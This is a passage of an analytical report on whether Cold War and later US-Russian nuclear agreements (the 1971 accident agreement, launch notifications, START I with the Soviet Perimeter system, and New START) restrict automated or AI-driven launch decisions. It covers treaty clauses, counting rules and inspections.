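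In Article 1, "as it deems necessary" probably qualifies both "maintain" and "improve", because it comes after both verbs and a state negotiating over its most secret equipment is unlikely to have meant to keep that equipment unchanged. If the phrase qualified only "improve", each party would have a firm duty to maintain its safeguards. A government that stopped requiring missile crews to turn keys would then have to show that the replacement was at least as safe, and Article 1 would be a real restriction on automatic launch.

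Each government must still judge honestly what is necessary. If it knew its launch software was defective and did nothing, it could hardly claim in good faith that it deemed nothing necessary. It also could not abandon safeguards altogether. But a breach would be visible only in the government's own test reports and internal correspondence.

Nobody can verify compliance with Article 1, because the agreement provides for no inspections or exchange of data. Neither side had to describe its safeguards in 1971, so there is no baseline for judging whether it has maintained them, and no common safety standard for judging whether they are adequate. A missing notice is easier to detect under Article 4 than under Article 3. A missile flying towards the other side shows up on its radars, so a missing Article 4 notice would be obvious. Under Article 3, only the state concerned knows what appeared on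 its warning screens. Officers are also unlikely to prioritise an Article 3 notice in a crisis. An officer in Stanislav Petrov's position who believes that the five missiles on his screen are reflected sunlight has little reason to alert Washington, and one who believes they are real has more urgent duties.

According to FAS, the parties to the agreement undertook to consult on questions that might arise and to discuss amendments that would reduce the risks further. Washington or Moscow could therefore raise AI and other automation without a new treaty, although the other would have to agree to any result.

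### Consultations and launch notices

The Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War of 1973 is broader and vaguer. Both governments agreed not to threaten or use force against each other. If their relations involved the risk of a nuclear conflict, they would "immediately enter into urgent consultations" and make every effort to avert it. The Soviets first presented the idea to Henry Kissinger in 1972, and he later doubted that it had been worth the effort. The duty to consult arises from dangerous relations, which may last for weeks, and a government could consult throughout that period with its automatic launch system switched on. The agreement therefore does not clearly restrict automatic launch, even though a system that fires within minutes of a warning leaves no time to consult.

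In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers to handle their notices to each other. The agreement's text, published by the United Nations, places one center in each capital under that government's control. Translators and experts staff the centers, and a dedicated link connects them. The centers do not replace the hotline or manage crises. In 2013 the United States and Russia decided to use the link for information about cyber incidents too, but the crisis over Ukraine soon halted the joint working group behind that decision. Proposals for an AI incident hotline have since returned to the idea.

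The centres' most important routine messages are those required by the launch notification agreement of 31 May 1988. It requires at least 24 hours' notice of every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, in any direction. The notice must give the planned date, launch area and impact area, and it remains valid for four days if the launch is delayed. An agreement of September 1989 added a requirement for 14 days' notice of one major strategic exercise with heavy bombers each year. START I later required further notices. These notices make it less likely that anyone will mistake a test for an attack. They would help warning software as much as they would help an officer, provided that someone enters them into the system.

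The agreements do not help with rockets launched by countries outside them. In 1995 Russian officers mistook a Norwegian research rocket for American submarine missiles. The scare strengthened interest in sharing data, and in June 2000 the two governments signed a memorandum on a joint centre in Moscow. Sixteen Americans and 19 Russians would have worked there around the clock, exchanging launch data from their warning systems, including data on other countries' missiles. This would have protected against faulty warning software better than any notice, because each side could have checked its own data against data from independent sensors. The centre never opened, which Alberque and colleagues blame on disputes over missile defence, funding, liability and taxes. The two sides abandoned the effort after Russia violated the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty.

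### Interference with command and control networks

The most explicit language on command systems is in the *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (1990), which the two countries' top military officers signed in June 1989 and the United Nations later registered. Article I defines interference with command and control networks as actions that "hamper, interrupt or limit" the signals and systems through which armed forces control their personnel and equipment. Under Article II, each side must take measures to prevent its forces from interfering in a way that could harm the other's personnel or equipment. A side that detects interference may inform the other, which must stop promptly if it finds that its own activities are the cause.

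The definition would include the network that carries a launch order, but the duty applies only in peacetime, when the two forces are operating close to each other. A typical case is a warship whose jammer disrupts a nearby vessel. The article covers the activities of equipment as well as personnel, so it should apply even if the jammer switched itself on. It would not cover a hacker in Moscow who gets into a computer in Omaha, because the hacker is not operating near the other side's forces. The agreement's definition of aircraft also excludes spacecraft, so damage to a warning satellite would not count as damage to equipment. In 1989, Soviet and American officials also said that the pact refers only to unintentional acts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pact on Accidental Clashes OKd*.

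Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It* suggests that the two countries could draw on the clause when they discuss how to prevent cyber incidents that might lead to an accidental war. That is reasonable for outside attacks, since the clause protects each side's network from the other, but it leaves each side free to automate its own. The most useful feature for a future rule may be the Joint Military Commission, which was to meet at least once a year and consider compliance.

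### The 1994 detargeting pledge

Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin came closer to regulating software in 1994, although only through a political commitment. In their Moscow Declaration, they announced that by 30 May they would order the detargeting of their strategic nuclear missiles. Detargeting applied to the target data in the missiles' guidance computers and was meant to keep a missile launched by accident from flying to a target in the other country. The missiles, warheads and crews stayed where they were.

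Neither side could check whether the other had complied, because satellites cannot detect what is stored in a missile's guidance computer and the declaration did not provide for inspections. The change was also easy to reverse, since an American missile crew already has to enter a strike plan before it turns its keys. Russia Matters describes the pledge's present status as "unclear".

The pledge is much more specific than Article 1 of the 1971 agreement, which lets each state decide what measures to take. The pledge named a class of missile, a technical condition and a date. But unlike Article 1, it was not legally binding.

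### Which agreements still work in 2026

Russia and the United States still notify each other of launches, even though New START has expired. The legal status of some older agreements is less well documented. Russia Matters' inventory mostly dates from January 2020 and is not an official treaty list.

| Agreement | Latest evidence of its status |
|---|---|
| Hotline memorandum, 1963 | In force in January 2020 (Russia Matters) |
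| Reducing the risk of nuclear war, 1971 | In force in January 2020 (Russia Matters); no end date |
| Prevention of nuclear war, 1973 | In force, of unlimited duration (Russia Matters) |
| Risk reduction centres, 1987 | In force in January 2020 (Russia Matters) |
| Launch notification, 1988 | Both sides still exchanging notices in 2026 (Alberque and colleagues) |
| Dangerous military activities, June 1989 | In force in January 2020 (Russia Matters); either side can end it on six months' notice |
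| Strategic exercises, September 1989 | In force in April 2025 (Alberque and colleagues) |

The official evidence of remaining in force is best for the 1988 agreement and the exercise agreement. Alberque and colleagues quote a compliance report by the US State Department (2025), which says that both "remain in force independent of New START". The report mainly covers 2024, but because the agreements are independent of New START, the treaty's expiry could not end either of them. Under the text from the US Department of Defense (1989), a party must give 12 months' written notice to leave the exercise agreement.

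Launch notices under the 1988 agreement continued after Russia suspended New START in 2023. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov first said that all information exchanges under New START had stopped, including missile test warnings, but he clarified the next day that the 1988 notices would continue, according to Isachenkov's *Russia pledges to continue missile test notices under Cold War-era deal*. Russia also notified Washington before it fired its Oreshnik missile at Ukraine in November 2024. In March 2026, a month after New START expired, Ryabkov was asked about an American Minuteman III test and said that the 1988 agreement "is working", according to B92's *Moscow admits* (2026). The Russian Foreign Ministry repeated in August that it sends the United States notices on a reciprocal basis, according to *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026),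 from the Russian state outlet RT. These are Russian statements, but Alberque and colleagues also find that both countries have kept to the agreement. They take the lack of accusations from either side as a sign that this has continued since New START expired.

There is less evidence about whether the leaders' hotline works. The 2020 inventory records only the legal status of the hotline memorandum, which could be in force even if the equipment were broken. Military contacts have improved a little. In February 2026, the US European Command announced that it was restoring high-level talks with the Russian armed forces.

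None of these agreements binds China. It has had a hotline with the United States since 1998, but the two have no launch notification agreement like the one China has had with Russia since 2009. In July 2026, China tested a submarine-launched missile a few hours after notifying several Pacific nations. In August, 41 states called for at least 24 hours' notice of such launches, and China's disarmament ambassador rejected their statement (Gokce (2026), in *41 nations urge 24-hour advance notice for ballistic missile, space launches*). The United States has proposed launch notices and crisis communication among all five nuclear-weapon states, but the State Department said in May 2026 that these efforts "have not yet gained consensus" (quoted in Congressional Research Service, *Nuclear Risk Reduction*).

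Other nuclear powers have copied parts of the American and Soviet model. France reached an agreement on accidental nuclear war with Moscow in 1976, and Britain did so in 1977, but neither agreement requires the parties to announce missile launches. In 2005, India and Pakistan agreed to announce ballistic missile tests, and in 2007 they signed an agreement on nuclear weapons accidents. On 9 March 2022, India accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile, which flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistani airspace before it crashed. The 2005 agreement does not cover cruise missiles. India did not use its hotlines to Pakistan, and acknowledged the launch 48 hours later at a press conference.

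## START I and the Soviet Perimeter system

START I limited missiles, bombers and warheads, which the agreements on accidental war did not limit. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it on 31 July 1991, and it was in force from December 1994 to December 2009. Throughout that time Moscow appears to have kept Perimeter, a command system that could send launch orders after an attack had killed the leadership. Perimeter is a good test of whether a treaty on weapons also restricts automated command, because it sent its orders by missile and START I counted missiles.

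### From SALT to START

Nazarkin, who headed the Soviet delegation that completed START I, recalls in *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (2021) that the United States and the Soviet Union announced they would negotiate on strategic arms on 1 July 1968, the day they signed the NPT. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) came first and led to an interim agreement in 1972 that froze the number of missile launchers on each side. SALT II, signed in 1979, put launchers and heavy bombers under one ceiling, but the US Senate never approved it.

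The SALT negotiators counted launchers because satellites could see them but could not see warheads or spare missiles in storage. START I kept the launcher as its basic unit, but it reduced the numbers instead of only capping them and sent inspectors to check what satellites could not see.

The two sides never agreed on a definition of "strategic offensive arms". A US government commentary, the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, explains that they instead listed the specific systems they wanted to limit. Article V allowed each side to modernize and replace its arms in any way the treaty did not prohibit. START I therefore permitted automated command unless a clause prohibited it.

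### The limits and how each side counted

The commentary gives each side's totals for September 1990, which can be compared with the limits in Article II. Throw-weight is the payload a missile can lift, and "heavy" missiles in practice meant the Soviet SS-18.

| | United States, 1990 | Soviet Union, 1990 | Final limit for each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed missiles and heavy bombers | 2,246 | 2,500 | 1,600 |
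| Accountable warheads | 10,563 | 10,271 | 6,000 |
| Warheads on ballistic missiles | 8,210 | 9,416 | 4,900 |
| Heavy land-based missiles | 0 | 308 | 154 |
| Warheads on heavy missiles | 0 | 3,080 | 1,540 |
| Throw-weight, in tonnes | 2,361 | 6,626 | 3,600 |

Another sublimit allowed each side 1,100 warheads on mobile land-based missiles. The Arms Control Association's *START I at a Glance* notes that it essentially affected only the Soviet Union, because the United States chose not to deploy such missiles. The cuts came in three phases, ending three, five and seven years after the treaty took effect. The collapse of the Soviet Union delayed their start until its successor states had joined through the Lisbon Protocol, and the parties completed the reductions in 2001, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

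The word "accountable" matters because a warhead under START I was "not a physical object, but a unit of account", as the American commentary puts it. Several counting rules fixed how many units a weapon was worth:

- Each deployed silo or submarine tube counted as holding one missile, even when it was empty.
- Each existing type of missile counted as carrying the number of warheads that a data memorandum assigned to it. The Trident D-5 submarine missile counted as eight, although by 2010 most carried fewer, according to the Arms Control Association. New START later counted the warheads actually loaded.
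- A new type of missile counted as carrying the largest number of reentry vehicles (the cones that bring warheads back through the atmosphere) in any of its flight tests. If a missile went through the motions of releasing one without doing so, that counted too.
- An American bomber with long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, and a Soviet one as eight. Each side had a quota of bombers to which this applied, and a bomber armed only with other nuclear weapons counted as one warhead however many it carried.

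The negotiators also worried that a state might test a large new missile with one or two reentry vehicles and add more later. They therefore set a minimum warhead count for most new types by dividing 40 percent of the missile's throw-weight by the weight of the lightest reentry vehicle tested on it and rounding down. A missile that could lift 1,100 kilograms and had a lightest reentry vehicle of 100 kilograms would count as at least four warheads, since 0.4 × 1,100 ÷ 100 = 4.4.

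The bomber rule, by contrast, undercounted weapons. The United States could equip up to 150 bombers with 20 cruise missiles each while declaring only ten per bomber, which left up to 1,500 weapons outside the count. The Soviet Union could leave out up to 1,440. Both governments knew the total was wrong but accepted it because it depended on things they could check.

### Data, telemetry and inspections

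The two sides exchanged complete data on their forces every six months and reported most changes within five days, under the US State Department's *START Treaty Notification Protocol*. The Luxembourg Forum's *Salutary Effect of Openness* counts 152 types of notification. Notifications normally went through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers.

Article X dealt with telemetry, the measurements that a missile transmits during a test flight. The testing side had to broadcast all of it without encryption or jamming, and hand over tapes and the data needed to help interpret them. It could withhold telemetry on at most eleven flights a year. Telemetry helped the other side work out a missile's throw-weight and how it released its reentry vehicles. It was of little use for studying command systems, because it described the flight and not how the launch order came about, and because the testing side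 chose what to measure.

Inspectors visited declared sites to compare the weapons there with the data. They could make up to 15 such visits a year to check updated figures, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding*. On other visits, they looked at the front of a deployed missile to confirm that it carried no more reentry vehicles than the treaty attributed to it. Monitors watched the exits of factories that made mobile missiles. Seven times a year, each side could also ask the other to bring mobile launchers or bombers into the open within 12 hours so that satellites could count them.

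A Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission met when either side asked. It settled disputes and could agree on additional measures to improve the treaty's "viability and effectiveness". The US Department of Defense lists commission agreements on subjects such as playback equipment for telemetry tapes, the Il-76 aircraft that carried inspectors, and the use of satellite receivers.

### How Perimeter reportedly worked

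Perimeter entered service in the mid-1980s. Its designers and most historians say the Soviets built it because they feared decapitation, an attack that kills the leaders before they can order a response. Missiles from a nearby submarine could reach Moscow in a few minutes. START I limited the number of submarine missiles but not where the submarines patrolled, so it did not remove this fear.

The best-known description is by the journalist David Hoffman in his book *The Dead Hand*. Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon*, a secondary account, quotes his version of the sequence:

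1. A "higher authority" who fears that a nuclear attack is under way flips a switch. This gives the "permission sanction", an advance authorization to launch.
2. Duty officers hurry to hardened concrete globes deep underground.
3. Seismic evidence shows that nuclear weapons are hitting the ground, and the officers have lost all communications.
4. If the permission came beforehand and both of these conditions hold, the duty officer can launch the command rockets.
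5. The command rockets, which Warrior Maven identifies as modified SS-17 missiles, transmit a launch signal to ordinary nuclear missiles in their silos.

Perimeter requires all the conditions to be met together, which gives some protection against mistakes. With the switch off, an earthquake that cut the telephone lines would have no effect. A false satellite alarm like the one in September 1983 would not be enough either, because no explosion would have shaken the ground. Perimeter responds only after an attack arrives, whereas a leader acting on satellite warning has to decide beforehand.

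The danger is greater once somebody switches the system on. In a severe crisis, one nuclear explosion from an accident or an attack by a third country might look like the start of an American strike, especially if communications failed at the same time. The public does not know how well the instruments could distinguish these cases.

### Whether a person remained in the chain

The evidence favours the view that Perimeter has a human crew, although press reports often describe it as fully automatic. The Moscow Times (2020), for example, cites reports of a system that would "automatically trigger ICBM launches". Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, brought the system to wide attention in the West in 1993 and called it a doomsday machine. In Hoffman's account, however, an officer takes the last step. Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet colonel who had worked on nuclear command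 systems, and Pavel Podvig, an analyst of Russian nuclear forces, also describe people in the bunker. Yarynich's testimony is the strongest because he knew the system from the inside. Still, the evidence consists mainly of recollections and interviews, and Russia has not published a technical description that could settle the matter.

It is harder to say how much the crew decided. The duty officer could presumably refuse to launch, but he would be in a sealed bunker with permission already granted, no outside contact, and no way to check instruments that indicated nuclear explosions above. Perimeter is best described as pre-delegation that depends on automated sensing, with a person at the end who can stop the launch but has very little information.

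His decision would also have a greater effect than that of an American missile crew, which cannot launch without a second crew. If the signal went straight to missiles in their silos, as Warrior Maven's description suggests, one bunker might have launched missiles based across the country without any decision by the crews who would normally launch them.

Yarynich nevertheless thought that the system made nuclear war less likely. A leader who received a doubtful warning could turn Perimeter on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if he was killed. Without it, he would have had to choose between launching at once and losing the chance to respond. This is a serious argument for automation, but it holds only if the leader trusts the system enough to wait and a mistake cannot satisfy its conditions. Perimeter also did little to deter an American attack while it was secret.

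Recent Russian statements reveal little about Perimeter's condition. Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the rocket forces, has said that Perimeter is functioning and has been improved, but Warrior Maven points out that it is unclear what he meant by either word. In November 2020, President Putin told officials to keep upgrading nuclear command and control systems "no matter how modern and advanced they may be today", according to the Kremlin's account of the meeting. He was speaking about command systems in general, and The Moscow Times brought up Perimeter. Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, taunted President Trump with an allusion to the "Dead Hand" during a public quarrel in the summer of 2025, but gave no information about the system.

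According to the Nautilus Institute's *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, Russia's ordinary chain of command runs through a Nuclear Strategic Forces Command and Control Center, which acts on the decision of the highest leadership. Perimeter would matter only if that chain had broken. Some version of Perimeter probably still exists, but Russian officials have not said which sensors it uses now or whether software now does any of the duty officers' work.

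### What START I says about launch control

Launch control appears only once in START I's main text, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces as *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*. In Article V, each side agrees not to convert silos used as launch control centres into silos that launch missiles. Only the Soviet Union had control centres of this kind, and the United States worried that they might one day hold uncounted missiles.

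The two chief negotiators added details in letters, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of Letters Exchanged by the Heads of Delegation* describes. When the Soviet Union eliminated a group of missile silos, it could destroy the associated control centre, convert it to another permitted purpose or keep it as it was. If it chose conversion and intended to open the silo, it had to give 30 days' notice, and American officials could visit to confirm that nobody was installing a missile launcher. The check did not cover the equipment used to transmit or carry out launch orders.

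The data exchange went a little further, as the US State Department's *START Treaty Annex J to the MOU* covers the geographic coordinates of launch control centres, including silos used for that purpose. The notification protocol requires coordinates again when a relevant change occurs. Each government could learn from this data where the other's missile crews worked, but not what the crews did or whether a machine could do it for them.

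START I inspectors probably could not inspect Perimeter's bunkers. The treaty limited most inspections to declared facilities, and the definition of "facility" in the US State Department's *Definitions Annex* does not list command posts. The treaty's articles do not mention seismic sensors, warning satellites or the radio links that carry launch orders. The communications they mention are those between the two governments' Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers.

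The treaty would also have revealed the least in a real emergency, when Perimeter mattered most. In such an emergency, Article XIV allowed either side to disperse its missiles, submarines and bombers as often and for as long as it liked. During a dispersal, it could suspend inspections and nearly all notifications, though not the launch notices under the 1988 agreement. The Soviet Union had to tell the United States that a dispersal had begun, but not that Perimeter had been switched on.

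The United States' better option for raising Perimeter in the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission was the commission's power to agree on additional measures. Any such measure required Soviet consent and a plausible claim that a rule on launch orders would make a treaty on weapon numbers work better. The commission was also supposed to discuss any "new kind" of strategic offensive arm, but Perimeter was a command system, not an arm, and was already several years old when the treaty was signed. Even for a new weapon, according to the American commentary, the owner did not have to delay deployment during the discussions.

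### How the command rockets counted

The treaty's articles do not mention the Soviet command rockets or the American Emergency Rocket Communications System, which did a similar job. Readers have to infer how the treaty treats them from its general counting rules.

The American case is fairly clear. The United States mounted the system's transmitters on a few Minuteman II missiles in place of their warheads. Article III identifies a missile that a state stores in stages, as the United States does, by its first stage, regardless of what the missile carries. Inspectors applied this rule literally. The *START Treaty Supplemental Documents* state that Minuteman II and Minuteman III missiles have the same first stage, so the United States put a permanent decal with the Roman numeral II or III on the motor case to tell them apart. A Minuteman II carrying a transmitter would therefore still have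 counted as one delivery vehicle and one warhead. The question hardly arose, because the United States retired the system in 1991, before the treaty took effect.

The same reasoning probably applies to the Soviet rockets. Article III lists the SS-17 as an existing type under its Soviet name, RS-16. It also provides that if a side has tested or deployed a ballistic missile to deliver weapons, every missile of that type counts as a weapon-delivery vehicle. The American commentary adds that an intercontinental missile with a non-nuclear warhead is still an intercontinental missile under the treaty. A command rocket built on an SS-17 would therefore have counted against the Soviet limits as one delivery vehicle and four warheads, the standard number for an SS-17, even though it carried no warhead. This small deduction seems to be the only restriction START I placed on Perimeter.

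Inspectors checked whether a missile carried too many reentry vehicles. A command rocket carried none, so an inspector who chose one and looked under its nose cone would have had no reason to object.

Some doubt remains because the two sides agreed to exempt certain rockets. According to FAS, the United States told Soviet negotiators in January 1991 that Pegasus, a new rocket for launching satellites, was neither a weapon-delivery vehicle nor a ballistic missile under the treaty, and they accepted this. An agreed statement also exempted an American booster called STARS on the grounds that it was not the Polaris A-3, an old submarine missile. Moscow could have argued that a rocket carrying only a transmitter was just as harmless.

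The argument for exempting the command rocket from START I would have been weaker than the one for Pegasus, because Pegasus was a new design and the command rocket was a modified weapon. The silo would also have weakened the argument, since the treaty counted every deployed silo launcher as containing a missile. The parties also agreed that their list of existing missile types was complete, and it has no separate entry for a command rocket. START I therefore very probably counted both the missile and its launcher, regardless of function. It is unclear whether Moscow ever told Washington which silos held the transmitters.

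The negotiators did distinguish weapons by function when a side could make the difference visible. Bombers of the same type fell into different categories depending on whether they carried long-range nuclear cruise missiles, and the two categories had to look different. According to the American analysis of the letters, the United States agreed to cover the external points on the B-1 where such missiles could be attached, using a process equivalent to welding. A similar rule could have required visible markings on command rockets, but the markings would have shown an attacker which missiles to destroy first without revealing the conditions for firing them.

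## New START: its limits, its inspections and its expiry in 2026

Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in Prague on 8 April 2010, four months after START I expired. The US Senate approved it by 71 votes to 26, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020), and it took effect on 5 February 2011. Its inspections were simpler and cheaper than START I's, and it counted the warheads actually on each missile instead of assigning a fixed number to each missile type. This gave each government better information about the other's missiles, but not about how the other would decide to launch them.

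### The three limits and the counting rules

Article II of the *New START Treaty* gave each side seven years to come under three limits:

- 700 deployed intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers
- 1,550 warheads on those missiles and bombers
- 800 missile launchers and heavy bombers, whether deployed or not

A launcher is the silo, submarine tube or vehicle that holds and fires a missile. START I treated every silo as full, but under New START a silo and its missile both counted as non-deployed while the missile was away for maintenance. The US State Department's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* explains that the limit of 800 was meant to stop either side from keeping many empty launchers and spare bombers for a sudden expansion.

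New START's warhead limit covered every reentry vehicle on a deployed missile, nuclear or conventional. Decoys on a nuclear missile did not count, and inspectors could use radiation detectors to confirm that an object was not nuclear. START I had counted four warheads for an SS-17, even if it was a command rocket like those in Perimeter and carried only a transmitter. Russia no longer had the SS-17 on its list of missiles in 2010, but under New START a command rocket built on one of the listed types would probably have counted as one missile and no warheads.

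Each bomber counted as one warhead, although the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* puts the maximum load at 16 to 20 weapons. Neither side routinely kept nuclear weapons on its bombers, so counting the weapons actually on board would have given zero. The State Department defended the low figure by arguing that bombers are slow and unsuited to a first strike. Both governments announced that they had met all three limits by the deadline of 5 February 2018.

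### Data exchanges and inspections

The two sides kept a shared database of their missiles, launchers, bombers and bases. As under START I, they updated all of it every six months and reported most changes within five days. They had to give warhead numbers only in the six-monthly update. Every missile and heavy bomber had a unique identifying number that inspectors could check against the database. A side also had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuel missile left the factory, so that the other could watch for it by satellite.

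New START required much less telemetry than START I because it had fewer limits on missile design to check. The parties exchanged recordings from an equal number of test flights, up to five a year.

Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. Ten were "Type One" inspections at bases for ICBMs, submarines and bombers. The inspectors chose a missile at short notice, and the hosts opened it to show how many reentry vehicles it held, usually under covers that hid their design. The other eight were "Type Two" inspections, which examined sites that held only non-deployed weapons, such as storage and repair sites, or confirmed that a side had destroyed or converted a weapon. Each side also had to exhibit new types of missile. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits?*, negotiators agreed on the inspectors' equipment down to "two rolls of adhesive tape".

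The parties also agreed on places that inspectors would not visit. According to the State Department's analysis, they listed submarines under repair as being at their home bases. This kept inspectors out of the shipyards, because nobody could adequately protect the sensitive equipment there. Satellites could generally track the submarines anyway. A command post has equipment at least as sensitive, but a satellite cannot observe what that equipment does.

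### A worked example

Suppose a country has 400 ICBMs with one warhead each, 240 submarine missiles carrying 1,090 warheads between them, and 60 bombers. It also has 100 empty launchers.

- Deployed missiles and bombers: 400 + 240 + 60 = 700
- Warheads: 400 + 1,090 + 60 = 1,550
- Launchers and bombers: 400 + 240 + 60 + 100 = 800

The example is close to the real American force. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports 400 deployed ICBMs with one warhead each, and an average of four or five warheads on each submarine missile. The average in the example is about 4.5.

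This country is exactly at all three limits. If it puts one more warhead on a submarine missile, it will have 1,551 and breach the treaty. It could make room by taking a warhead off another missile or retiring a bomber. Yet it could load 20 nuclear weapons onto each of its 60 bombers, 1,200 in all, and they would still count as 60 warheads.

Suppose the country installs software that launches its 640 missiles whenever its sensors report an attack. Nobody has to approve the launch, and the officers who held the launch keys are no longer on duty.

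| Treaty measure | What it covered | Effect of the software |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of 700 | Deployed missiles and bombers | Still 700 |
| Limit of 1,550 | Reentry vehicles, plus one warhead per bomber | Still 1,550 |
| Limit of 800 | Launchers and bombers | Still 800 |
| Database | Numbers, types, locations and technical characteristics of weapons | No change in the weapons to record |
| Notifications | Changes in that data, such as a missile leaving its silo | No such change to report |
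| Unique identifiers | One number for each missile and bomber | Same numbers |
| Telemetry | Measurements broadcast during a test flight | Begins only once the missile moves |
| Type One inspections | Deployed weapons and their warheads | Same count |
| Type Two inspections | Non-deployed, converted or eliminated weapons | Same count |
| Exhibitions | New types and converted weapons | No new type to exhibit |

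Under the treaty's definitions, a country would have to declare a new type of missile if it changed the number of stages or the propellant, or altered certain dimensions by more than three percent. Installing a different launch program changes none of these. The definition of an ICBM launcher comes closer to covering software, since it includes a device "intended or used to contain, prepare for launch, and launch an ICBM". A program can prepare and launch a missile but cannot contain one, so it is at most a component of the launcher, and installing it does not add a launcher to the count.

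The treaty's list of facilities includes bases, factories, storage sites and test ranges, but no command posts or warning sites. START I's database gave the coordinates of launch control centres. New START's database seems to have given less information about these centres, which the State Department's description of its nine sections does not mention. An inspector who noticed that a missile base had fewer officers than before would have had no declared figure to check this against. He could not have asked the remaining officers directly, because inspectors could communicate with the host country's personnel only through their escorts.

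### Clauses that might have covered automation

Article II gave each party the right to determine "the composition and structure of its strategic offensive arms". The State Department's analysis gives numbers and types as examples, so the clause mainly let a country choose its own mix of missiles and bombers. A government could argue that "structure" also includes how it commands them. The argument would hardly matter, because no other clause prohibited automation and a government therefore didn't need an explicit right to it.

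Article V kept START I's permission to modernize and replace strategic offensive arms, subject to the rest of the treaty. New launch electronics in a silo would fall under this permission. The treaty neither permitted nor prohibited software in a distant command post, because such software is not part of a weapon. In his letter to the Senate, printed in the U.S. Senate's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010), Obama presented the freedom to structure and modernize American forces as one of the treaty's merits, so the senators who voted for it would not have expected a hidden restriction on command systems.

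The second paragraph of Article V offers a better argument for covering automated command. It allowed a party that believed a "new kind of strategic offensive arm" was emerging to raise it in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, the body that handled questions about the treaty. The State Department defines new kinds as offensive arms of strategic range that do not fit the treaty's existing definitions. An automated Minuteman still fits the definition of an ICBM, and the software that launches it has no range, so neither meets the State Department's definition. A party could still argue that 640 missiles under a machine's control are a new kind of arm because they behave differently in a crisis from 640 under a president's control.

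Even a successful argument would have led only to a discussion in the commission, and the owner could deploy the weapon in the meantime, as under START I. Either side could also raise other concerns in the commission, so the United States could have asked Russia about automated launch without calling it an arm. The commission could change the treaty's protocol, but only in ways that did not affect substantive rights or obligations. A duty to keep a human in the launch decision would have affected these, so it would have required an amendment ratified by both countries.

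Article VIII comes closest to covering a change in how nuclear forces are commanded. If a party determined that its own actions might lead to "ambiguous situations", it had to take measures to increase confidence and predictability. These measures could include giving advance information about the "increased readiness of strategic offensive arms". Switching on a system that can launch missiles without approval would plausibly increase readiness, since the missiles could be launched sooner. If the other party detected the change, it might well see it as preparation for war.

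But the duty in Article VIII began only when a party decided that its own actions might be ambiguous, as the State Department's analysis stresses. A government that kept its system secret would expect no ambiguity, because nobody else would know about it. If it did see a problem, it could choose the remedy, and giving advance information was only one option. The duty in the 1971 agreement to maintain safeguards "as it deems necessary" has the same weakness. Article VIII also gave inspectors nothing to check.

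### Poseidon and uncrewed bombers

Poseidon is an uncrewed, nuclear-powered Russian torpedo designed to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean. In a January 2026 interview quoted in Russia Matters' *Is There Life After New START?* (2026), Medvedev named it among the "new, very powerful types of weapons" that Russia was developing. It often comes up in discussions of AI and nuclear weapons because it has to navigate by itself. New START did not limit Poseidon, and would not have limited a version with a human pilot either, because the treaty covered ballistic missiles of certain ranges and heavy bombers, not torpedoes.

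Poseidon fits the description of a "new kind" of arm because it is an offensive weapon of strategic range that falls outside the existing definitions. The United States said in the negotiations that it would not treat future non-nuclear systems as new kinds, but this exception would not apply to Poseidon, a nuclear-armed torpedo. The United States could therefore have asked the commission to consider whether the treaty should cover Poseidon. Russia would have had to discuss the question but could have continued to deploy the weapon.

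The two countries could have agreed to count each Poseidon and its launcher, and inspectors could have counted them much as they counted missiles. That would still not have settled whether a person or a program orders the launch. Autonomy in the delivery vehicle is separate from automation of command, because a president can order the launch of an autonomous torpedo and a program can order the launch of an ordinary ballistic missile. Every ballistic missile already flies without human help once its crew has turned the keys, and nobody describes this as handing over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A rule against autonomous delivery vehicles would therefore not prevent automated command, nor would a rule against automated command prevent autonomous delivery vehicles.

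The distinction would be harder to maintain for a weapon that could wait before attacking. A ballistic missile reaches its target in about half an hour, but a torpedo could in principle lie off a coast for days with instructions to attack if it lost contact with home or detected an explosion. The weapon would then automate part of the launch decision, much like Perimeter. This is speculation about underwater vehicles, not a description of Poseidon, but it shows that a future treaty would need to regulate what such weapons may do after release as well as count them.

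One provision of New START made a bomber's legal status depend on whether it had a crew. The treaty defined an aircraft as a "manned machine", and its definition of a heavy bomber relied on that definition, so a newly designed bomber with no crew would seem to have fallen outside the limits until the parties agreed otherwise. The answer is less clear for an existing B-52 converted to fly without a crew, because the treaty classified bombers by type. The analysis also mentions "remotely piloted airplanes" in another definition, which is hard to reconcile with the requirement that every airplane be manned. The drafters were probably trying to separate bombers from drones and cruise missiles, and were not thinking about nuclear decision-making. Removing the president from the launch decision would not have changed any weapon's status under the treaty.

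### Whether the treaty reduced the pressure to automate

A defender of New START can accept all of this and still argue that the treaty made automation less tempting. Governments want faster warning and response because they fear a surprise attack that would destroy their weapons or kill their leaders. A government that knows what weapons its rival has, and talks to it regularly, has less to fear and can take more time to decide.

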